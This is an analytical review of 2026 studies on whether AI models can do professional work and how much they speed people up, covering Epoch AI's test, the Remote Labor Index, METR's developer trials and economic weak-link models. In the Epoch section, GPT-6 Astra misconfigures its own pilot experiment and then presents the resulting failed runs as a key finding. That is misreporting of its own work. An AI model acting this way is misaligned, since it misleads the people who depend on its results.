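In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks of the kind its own employees do. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

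Epoch graded the results against lists of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean that they are two-thirds of the way to automating the work.

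The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style, the model put in so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

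Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, even though the two models in the title lead Epoch's index of general ability. OpenAI had advertised GPT-6.2 Astra that month as "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A competent employee is a much lower bar than the best person in the world, so the failure is informative. But the evaluation covers only a handful of tasks at one organisation, and a real new employee could ask a colleague what the chart was for. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing the evaluation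 no matter how much of the work they take over.

### Freelance projects and software

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. Human judges compare each model's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a success only if the model's version is at least as good. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026.

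The failures are often visible only to someone who opens the files. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to supply an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An AI judge that the researchers built to replace the human ones ranked the models in roughly the right order, but its success rates for the two newest models it graded were two to three times the true rates.

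The figure rose sixfold in less than a year, and it is probably higher now because Anthropic has released better models since July. By this index, the models are still far from outperforming professionals on most of these projects.

OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, but the same model succeeded on only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference is probably because GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit a language model better than 3D design or animation. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. They warn, however, that even high scores would not imply that a model could do a whole job, because the tasks are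 well-defined and relatively self-contained.

Results in programming, where language models are strongest, also depend on what counts as success. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which uses tests to check repairs to real software. But it scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, where the coding company Cognition applied the standards of production code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A program's maintainers may reject a repair that passes every test, for example because it duplicates existing code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in Anthropic's comparison in November. The two versions of the test differ, so the rise from 29.3% does not measure progress.

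Partial credit can make models look closer to finishing the work than they are. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, the leading model earned an average score of 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks. The top completion rate was lower on Terminal-Bench-Science, which Stanford researchers and others assembled from scientists' own workflows. Claude Opus 5, the best model in its first results, completed 30% of 70 tasks.

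### Thousands of ordinary tasks

The largest study of ordinary work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), tested more than 40 models on realistic examples written for thousands of tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their occupations. People with experience of each job rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A rating of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, 8 meant average quality, and 9 meant superior.

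From more than 17,000 ratings, the researchers estimated the chance that an answer would be usable as it stood. If *T* is the number of minutes the task takes a person, their formula is:

P(usable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.09 − 0.31 log₁₀ T))

This formula gives 63% for a task that takes a person an hour and 56% for one that takes ten hours, a surprisingly small difference. The quality required matters more. The equivalent formulas for the higher ratings give a 52% chance that an answer to a one-hour task would be at least average, and about a 28% chance that it would be superior. Success also varied by type of job, from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

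These averages include old and small models. The best models did better, and their success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in the spring of 2024 to about 65% by the third quarter of 2025. The study includes no model released in 2026, so it understates what models can do now. It also leaves out a good deal of work, because the researchers kept only tasks that involve text and on which they estimated a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They caution that the success rates do not translate directly into shares of jobs.

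Within those limits, the models did better in the study than in Epoch's test. A "minimally sufficient" answer to a written request is easier to produce than a finished piece of work that meets an organisation's standards. Producing one is also far from outperforming the best people, since even the top rating required only an answer better than an average worker's.

### Why models can prove theorems but fail at charts

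Models are strongest where a computer can check the answer. During training, developers can automatically reward a model for each correct proof or working program, which is much harder to do for a good research idea. When the model is later used to search for a proof, it can fail thousands of times and needs to succeed only once, because the checker rejects the failed attempts. Nobody has a program that rejects cluttered charts or pointless experiments, so a person has to look at each one.

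Language models can trail the best people even when the measure of success is clear. In the card-based video game Slay the Spire, a player either wins or loses. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its games at the basic level, but that at the hardest level the best model wins only 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

Missing context explains other failures. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, gives the example of a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through. She had not asked, but a good accountant would have told her.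 Employees learn what to volunteer from colleagues and past mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models improve with practice in the board game Epoch uses to test whether they do.

Success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer, and in the O*NET study it falls only slightly. Longer jobs do give a model more chances to go wrong. If a job had 100 steps and a model got each one right 99% of the time, it would complete all of them without error only 37% of the time. But errors accumulate only when nobody catches them, and in the Riemann proof, which ran to 17 million lines, Lean caught every one. Models still cannot do some short jobs at all, such as transcribing a piece of music.

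METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long people take to do tasks mostly in programming and research. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the more recent pace is closer to every four months. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America reports. But such figures may not carry over to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI found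 in practice and 41 times Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap of that size would still matter to an employer deciding what to delegate.

### Who would have to adopt

When a language model outperforms the best people in a field, they have to adopt it if rivals can use it against them. Cryptography is the clearest case. An attacker can run a model against a signature scheme whether or not its designers approve of models, so designers who don't test a scheme with models risk having someone else find a flaw after banks or governments already rely on the scheme. Chess grandmasters face similar pressure because their opponents prepare with engines.

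The pressure to adopt language models is narrower in mathematics. Someone who hopes to be first to solve a famous problem can hardly refuse a tool that has just solved several. But many mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and an unreadable proof doesn't explain that. Those who teach, or who study questions that nobody is racing to answer, can still refuse without much harm to their careers. In medicine, if the results hold up outside simulations, a doctor who ignored a much more accurate diagnostic system would be failing patients. Competition alone might not force the doctor to change, because patients can seldom tell how accurate a diagnosis was, but hospitals, insurers and courts might.

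These results apply only partly to ordinary work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, argues that the effects of AI are concentrated in a few valuable fields, such as chip design and finance, and that many tasks already don't justify paying for the strongest model. An insurer gains nothing from a model's ability to prove theorems if its clerks deal with incomplete files and customers who don't know what to ask. Mollick, who is enthusiastic about the latest models, thinks Fable 5.2 almost matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that this excludes most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

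Freelancers are more at risk of being replaced by a model than employees are. A client who commissions an animation needs only the finished file, and can use a model once its work is good enough. An employer also relies on staff to notice problems and remember what happened last time. According to the July figures, a model could already replace the freelancer on about one in six projects in the Remote Labor Index.

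A model can be useful to a good employee without matching that employee's work. A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save its user hours, or it may take longer to fix than writing a new one would. Only studies of people working with the models can show which is the case. Models are also getting closer to matching good employees on more tasks. Mertens and colleagues expect that by 2029, if progress continues at its recent pace, models will give minimally sufficient answers to 80% to 95% of the text-based tasks they studied. They regard that pace as an upper bound, and expect near-perfect reliability to take several years more.

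## How much do language models speed up individual tasks?

### The early trials

In the best-known early trials, people who worked with language models mostly gained between 15% and 50% in speed, output or quality. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises four of these trials. In one, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals. Those with ChatGPT finished 0.83 standard deviations faster, and graders rated their texts 0.45 standard deviations higher. If the times followed a bell curve, that speed gain would make the typical participant with ChatGPT faster than about 80% of those without it.

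Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company was introducing an AI assistant, and estimated that the assistant let them resolve 15% more issues per hour. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was over 40% higher in quality. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, and those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks.

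All four teams tested models that are now obsolete, so their figures probably understate what current tools can do. But the choice of tasks may have inflated those figures. The consultants' gains came from tasks the researchers chose as suitable for AI. On another task, which the researchers chose because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI gave the right answer less often than those without.

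*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) points out two weaknesses in the programming studies. Some studies used artificial exercises. In one experiment, AI made developers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, but few programmers do that for a living, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. Other studies used real work but counted lines of code or pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before accepting. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because a model may write wordier code or a developer may split one change into three.

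### Experienced programmers who got slower

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a randomized controlled trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the toss, using AI could not inflate the number of tasks by changing what counted as one.

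The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, at about two hours each. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in models, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so that −50% would mean that AI halved the time. They estimated S at +19%, which means that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval, or the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the coin tosses had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the researchers used the developers' own forecasts to correct for that.

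Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, so the model could not find them out. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best, probably because an expert who already knows which line to change gains little from explaining the problem to a model.

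Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the rest, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where they thought AI could help a great deal.

Sixteen developers is also a small group, and a repeat of the trial might give a very different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates how different, using the typical variation between trials in collections of medical and economic experiments. It finds that the average effect could be anywhere from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase, with a 66% to 79% chance of a slowdown. This range is rough because the economic collection contained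 only six sets of trials. The METR result is still strong evidence that AI can slow experts down on familiar code, but it is much weaker evidence about programmers in general.

### Feeling faster

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result, and their predictions were further off, with average expected cuts of 39% and 38%.

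The developers had a fairly good sense of which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference that AI made. This is an easy mistake, because a developer who finishes a task with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. Some of the developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter.

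Many of the developers kept using Cursor. If people will keep using a tool that makes their work easier even when it slows them down, language models can spread widely among programmers without making them any faster.

### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with better tools. By then many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

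In less than a year, METR's estimate of AI's effect went from a 19% increase in the time developers needed to an 18% decrease. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

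Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. An agent would save one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two. Doing all ten with the agent would take 76 hours instead of 100, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which the agent helps most, the trial covers eight tasks that take 72 hours instead of 80, and the researchers measure a saving of only 10%. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the tasks or people in a study differ from those left out. Randomly choosing which tasks are done with the agent does not remove it, because only the tasks that developers submit are compared. The developers who stayed out of the study probably lowered the estimate too, since the keenest users were the most likely to stay away.

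Some developers also submitted tasks but didn't finish them when the coin toss meant they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of these tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound, and that developers in early 2026 were likely getting more from AI than developers had a year before. Both conclusions seem right, but they don't establish how large the gain is. The selection effects involved a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias somewhat, but a few missing tasks like the one that takes two hours instead of 20 could change an average a lot.

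The refusals also suggest that an employer who banned AI would have trouble keeping some of its programmers. By late 2025, some programmers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on projects they had chosen themselves. Their reluctance does not prove that AI made them faster, since the first group had also liked tools that slowed them down.

### One model against another

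In November 2026 METR reported a pilot of a design that avoids these refusals. Everyone does the same task with a model's help, so nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI or has to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released a few months later. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

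This is a large improvement for a few months, but it is only relative to another model. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't show how much faster Fable 5 makes people than working by hand. If people using Opus 4.6 were no faster than by hand, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed, the figure would be 3.6. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed METR's first group, it would be only about 1.5.

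The task also suits a language model, because a computer can check whether a script runs faster. METR counted only the hours a person was actively working, which is reasonable for measuring labour but leaves out the cost of computing. Matching the old result in about half the time does not mean producing twice as much, because the first improvements to a slow program are usually the easiest to find. A second four hours may therefore achieve much less than the first.

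### Thirteen models and 500 professionals

Most trials test a single tool, so they cannot measure how much people gain as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested thirteen models. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform, and randomly assigned each to one of the models or to none. They did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for a grade of 5 or more.

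Participants with any model earned 81% more basic pay per minute than those without one. Everyone received the same basic fee, so the difference mostly reflects speed. Participants with a model also got higher grades, averaging 3.9 compared with 3.3. Including bonuses, they earned $1.79 a minute, compared with $0.73 for those without.

Each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by about 8%, which would add up to 22% over three years. Merali attributes 56% of this progress to more computing power in training and 44% to better methods. People's work did not get better grades when they used newer models, although the stronger models produced better work when they did the tasks alone. Merali's explanation is that people stop once the work seems good enough. If he is right, users who don't ask for better work, or don't recognise it, will miss some of what a better model can do.

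The gains were also much smaller on what Merali calls agentic tasks, which required several steps with other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI added $0.34 a minute on those tasks, which could easily have been chance, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing tasks. But the participants had only a text chatbot, so they had to move information between it and the other software themselves. Agents can now do much of that work, and Merali acknowledges that his design may understate what the models could do.

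This may be why his 8% a year is so much smaller than the gain in METR's pilot, in which people saved 45% of their time by switching to a model only a few months newer. A better agent can take over more of the steps in a task, while a chatbot user still has to read the documents and assemble the result, even if a better chatbot can supply better text. But the two tasks were very different, and one pilot on one script is not enough to establish how fast agents are improving at office work.

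Merali estimates that continued progress could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years. He reaches this figure by assuming that savings on half-hour tasks carry over to the whole economy, which his experiment did not test.

### Who gains most

In the four early trials, weaker or less experienced workers gained the most. Novice and lower-skilled support agents resolved 30% to 34% more issues per hour, while the most experienced agents gained very little. Consultants who started in the bottom half improved by 43%, and those in the top half by 17%.

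Cruces and colleagues found the same pattern among people with different levels of education. In late 2025 they gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve, presented as an email from a boss with several sources of information to analyse. Some had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Among people without it, the more educated group outscored the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations. Both groups did much better with the assistant, but the less educated gained more (1.242 standard deviations, against 0.834), which shrank the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. The scores measure the quality of the answers, so they do not show whether anyone worked faster.

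The participants then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, and less educated participants who had used it did slightly better than those who had not, so they had not handed over the work without learning anything. But among those who had used AI, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the two education groups reappeared. People who had relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task whether or not they put in much effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard.

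Other researchers have found that the strongest performers gain most. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. In Kenya, an AI business adviser raised earnings for entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well and lowered them for those whose businesses had been doing badly, with no gain on average. In a university debating competition, the better debaters benefited more from AI.

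The difference may depend on how much judgment the user needs. If a model gives a support agent a good answer, a novice can send it as well as a veteran can. An entrepreneur who asks how to increase sales gets a list of plausible ideas and has to know which of them would work in their business. If this is right, language models help weaker workers catch up where the task is narrow and the model is reliable, and help stronger workers pull ahead where someone has to choose what to do. The best workers would then often be under less pressure to adopt the models than average ones, although they may still lose some of their lead as others catch up.

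### Why self-reports mislead

People now report much larger gains than researchers have measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

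Both sets of answers could be honest, because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, making her ten times as fast on that task. She would never have spent ten hours on the chart, because it was worth only about as much to her as two hours of her ordinary work. Her hour with AI therefore produced about twice the value of an ordinary hour. The more people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, the more their gain in speed exceeds their gain in the value of what they produce.

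Time savings on suitable tasks also overstate the savings across a whole job. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) discusses an estimate that people finish a task in 80% less time when they use Claude. That is a fivefold speedup, but under a standard economic assumption it implies only about 17% more output overall, because the affected tasks have a weight of about 0.11 in the total (0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.17). METR thinks even that is probably too high, since people tend to give Claude the parts of a task where it saves them the most time.

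There are also reasons to doubt the survey's lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who said, in answer to at least two questions, that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. It found public results for only two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first group was working more slowly with AI. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the contrast suggests that people's estimates of past gains are unreliable.

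Self-reports still have some value as evidence. The median respondent said they would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, although METR considers the figure weak evidence. Surveys can also count people with very large gains, who may drop out of trials. The true average probably lies in the wide gap between the survey and trial estimates.

### What is known about the tools of late 2026

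The newest tools that these studies compared with unaided work date from late 2025, and METR's data on those were unreliable. The evidence on later models is indirect. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 both came after the second trial, and the pilot suggests that Fable 5 was a big improvement on at least one kind of task. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that coding agents had more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic. He started from the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. His estimate depends on an economic model to convert code output into productivity, and Anthropic's staff are not typical workers.

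The evidence makes it very likely that most programmers now work faster with AI than without it. It seems plausible that AI doubles their speed on suitable tasks. None of it supports a tenfold gain across a whole job, and there is much less evidence about lawyers, managers or accountants using current agents than about programmers.

A better estimate would require a new way of measuring how long work takes without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of about 50 tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a person without AI. Whenever a company released a new model, researchers would pay engineers to do the tasks with it and compare their times with the estimates. This would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. However, any error in an estimate would change the measured speedup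 by the same factor. For example, one suggested task is to write a basic interpreter for the programming language JavaScript, with an estimated time of 80 hours without AI. If an engineer with AI took eight hours, the speedup would appear to be tenfold, but if the task really took 40 hours without AI, the speedup would be only fivefold.

Timing engineers without AI would avoid the guesswork but might exaggerate the gain, because engineers who rely on the models may have become slower without them. *Cyborg evals* argues that an engineer today would need significantly longer to do a task by hand than an engineer did before language models. A firm deciding whether to ban AI next month should use today's slower time, because its current engineers would be doing the work. To measure how much the technology has added since 2022, researchers would need the time from before language models.

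## Why do gains on tasks shrink before they reach final output?

Suppose a language model could do 30% of an employee's job instantly, for free and without mistakes. The other 70% would still take as long as before, so a week's work would take 0.7 weeks, making the job 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. A better model could not improve on that unless it took over more of the job. If the model instead did its 30% five times as fast as the employee, the week's work would take 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76 weeks, a speedup of 1.32. Making those tasks instant rather than five times as fast therefore speeds up the whole job by less than 10%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do not speed up the parts of a program that must run in order.

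Partial automation, in which a machine does some of a job's tasks and people do the rest, also creates new work, because somebody has to check the machine's work. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), calls this a "verification tax". If checking took a third as long as doing the work by hand, the model's 30% of the job would still take up 10% of the employee's week, and the speedup would fall from 1.43 to 1.25. Frey adds that the person checking needs the same expertise the model was supposed to replace, so a firm can't simply give the job to someone lower-paid.

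### Weak links

A mistake in one task often spoils the others, but the calculation with time shares treats a job as a list of separate tasks. In Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the value of a product depends on the quality of every task that goes into it. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies this model to AI. In the model's simplest form, the qualities multiply. If a product takes ten tasks and workers do each at 95% of perfect quality, the result is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its potential value. A machine that did one of the tasks perfectly would raise this only to 63%, but a machine that did it at half quality would cut it to 32%.

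Frey gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, which filed an emergency motion with invented citations and other AI errors in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. The opposing lawyers found the mistakes. Any time the model saved in drafting was worth very little compared with the embarrassment.

Economists describe how well machine work can stand in for human work with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input replaces another. Below 1, extra machine output is worth little without more human effort. Let *A* be the amount of machine work and *H* the amount of human work. If both have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.25, output is

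Y = (0.5A⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Start with *A* and *H* both equal to 1, so that output is also 1. Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same gives (0.0625 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21, a gain of 21%. With unlimited machine work, the first term disappears and output is 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26. All the progress between twice as much machine work and an infinite amount is therefore worth about 4%. But if people also doubled their effort, output would double.

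These results depend heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, doubling *A* raises output by 33%, and unlimited *A* doubles it. At 1 or above, output has no ceiling, because enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. Anyone who argues that weak links will hold AI back needs evidence that the elasticity is below 1.

The economist Charles Jones applies the idea to whole economies. By his rule, fully automating tasks that account for a share *s* of spending raises output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*), the same formula as for time shares. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can already invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative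 technology of the modern era, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

### From lines of code to released software

Software is a good place to test the weak-link model because programmers leave records at every stage of their work. They write lines of code, save related changes together as a "commit", and bundle commits into pull requests for colleagues to review. Accepted changes become part of the project, and the developers periodically publish a new version, called a release. If weak links matter, AI's effect should be largest on lines of code and shrink at each later stage.

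Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools and when. Each developer who adopted a tool was matched with a similarly active one who never did, using the second developer's record from exactly one year earlier because by 2025 many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately. Both developers also had to be active at the matching date, because people often try new tools during busy spells. The researchers then measured how much each developer's output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

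The effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and of agents that work under a developer's supervision were as follows.

| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

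Agents that work alone and submit a finished pull request raised a developer's commits by another 34% of their earlier number. Together, the three kinds of tool raised commits by about 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues got these totals by adding up effects measured on different developers, some in 2022 and some in 2025, so the totals are less certain than the separate figures.

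Developers may adopt a tool when they are already busy, so the same comparison was run on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by about 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, but Docker may itself make developers more productive. Even if busy periods caused that entire rise, most of the effect of supervised agents on commits would remain.

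The figure for releases is weaker evidence. It covers only the small minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted the tool. It also varies a lot by product, from 29% for users of Claude Code to almost nothing for users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own supervised agent. And if developers put twice as many improvements into each release, users would benefit but the number of releases wouldn't change.

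Demirer and colleagues then fitted the weak-link model to the results for autocomplete. The best fit had an elasticity of 0.25, with a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output and 0.25 on human effort. With these values, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. Applying the formula at each of the five stages between lines of code and releases reduces the gain to about 9%. Autocomplete's measured effect on releases was 10%, so in this model even a perfect autocomplete would not have raised releases any further.

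Supervised agents increased releases by 20%, about twice that ceiling. Either these agents also help with later stages, as Demirer and colleagues think, or developers used some of the time they saved to finish and release more. Both explanations mean the ceiling can move. The elasticity is a rough estimate. It comes from fitting two parameters to five results, and the model assumes that every stage works the same way and that people put the same effort into each stage as before. The researchers call their production model highly stylised. But the gains shrink from stage to stage in the raw results too, so that finding doesn't depend on the model.

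### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that work piled up at the review stage in a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

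The company met the target in the tenth month. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself had little effect on output. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they personally started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

AI may not have caused all of the doubling, because the whole company was changing at the same time. By comparing each developer with colleagues in the same months, He et al. estimated that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18% over the period, and neither gain was clearly distinguishable from chance. Those methods probably understate an effect that grows with use, but their results show how uncertain its size is.

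Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller changes. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was about 44% in projects started since 2022, but a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed experts on mature code.

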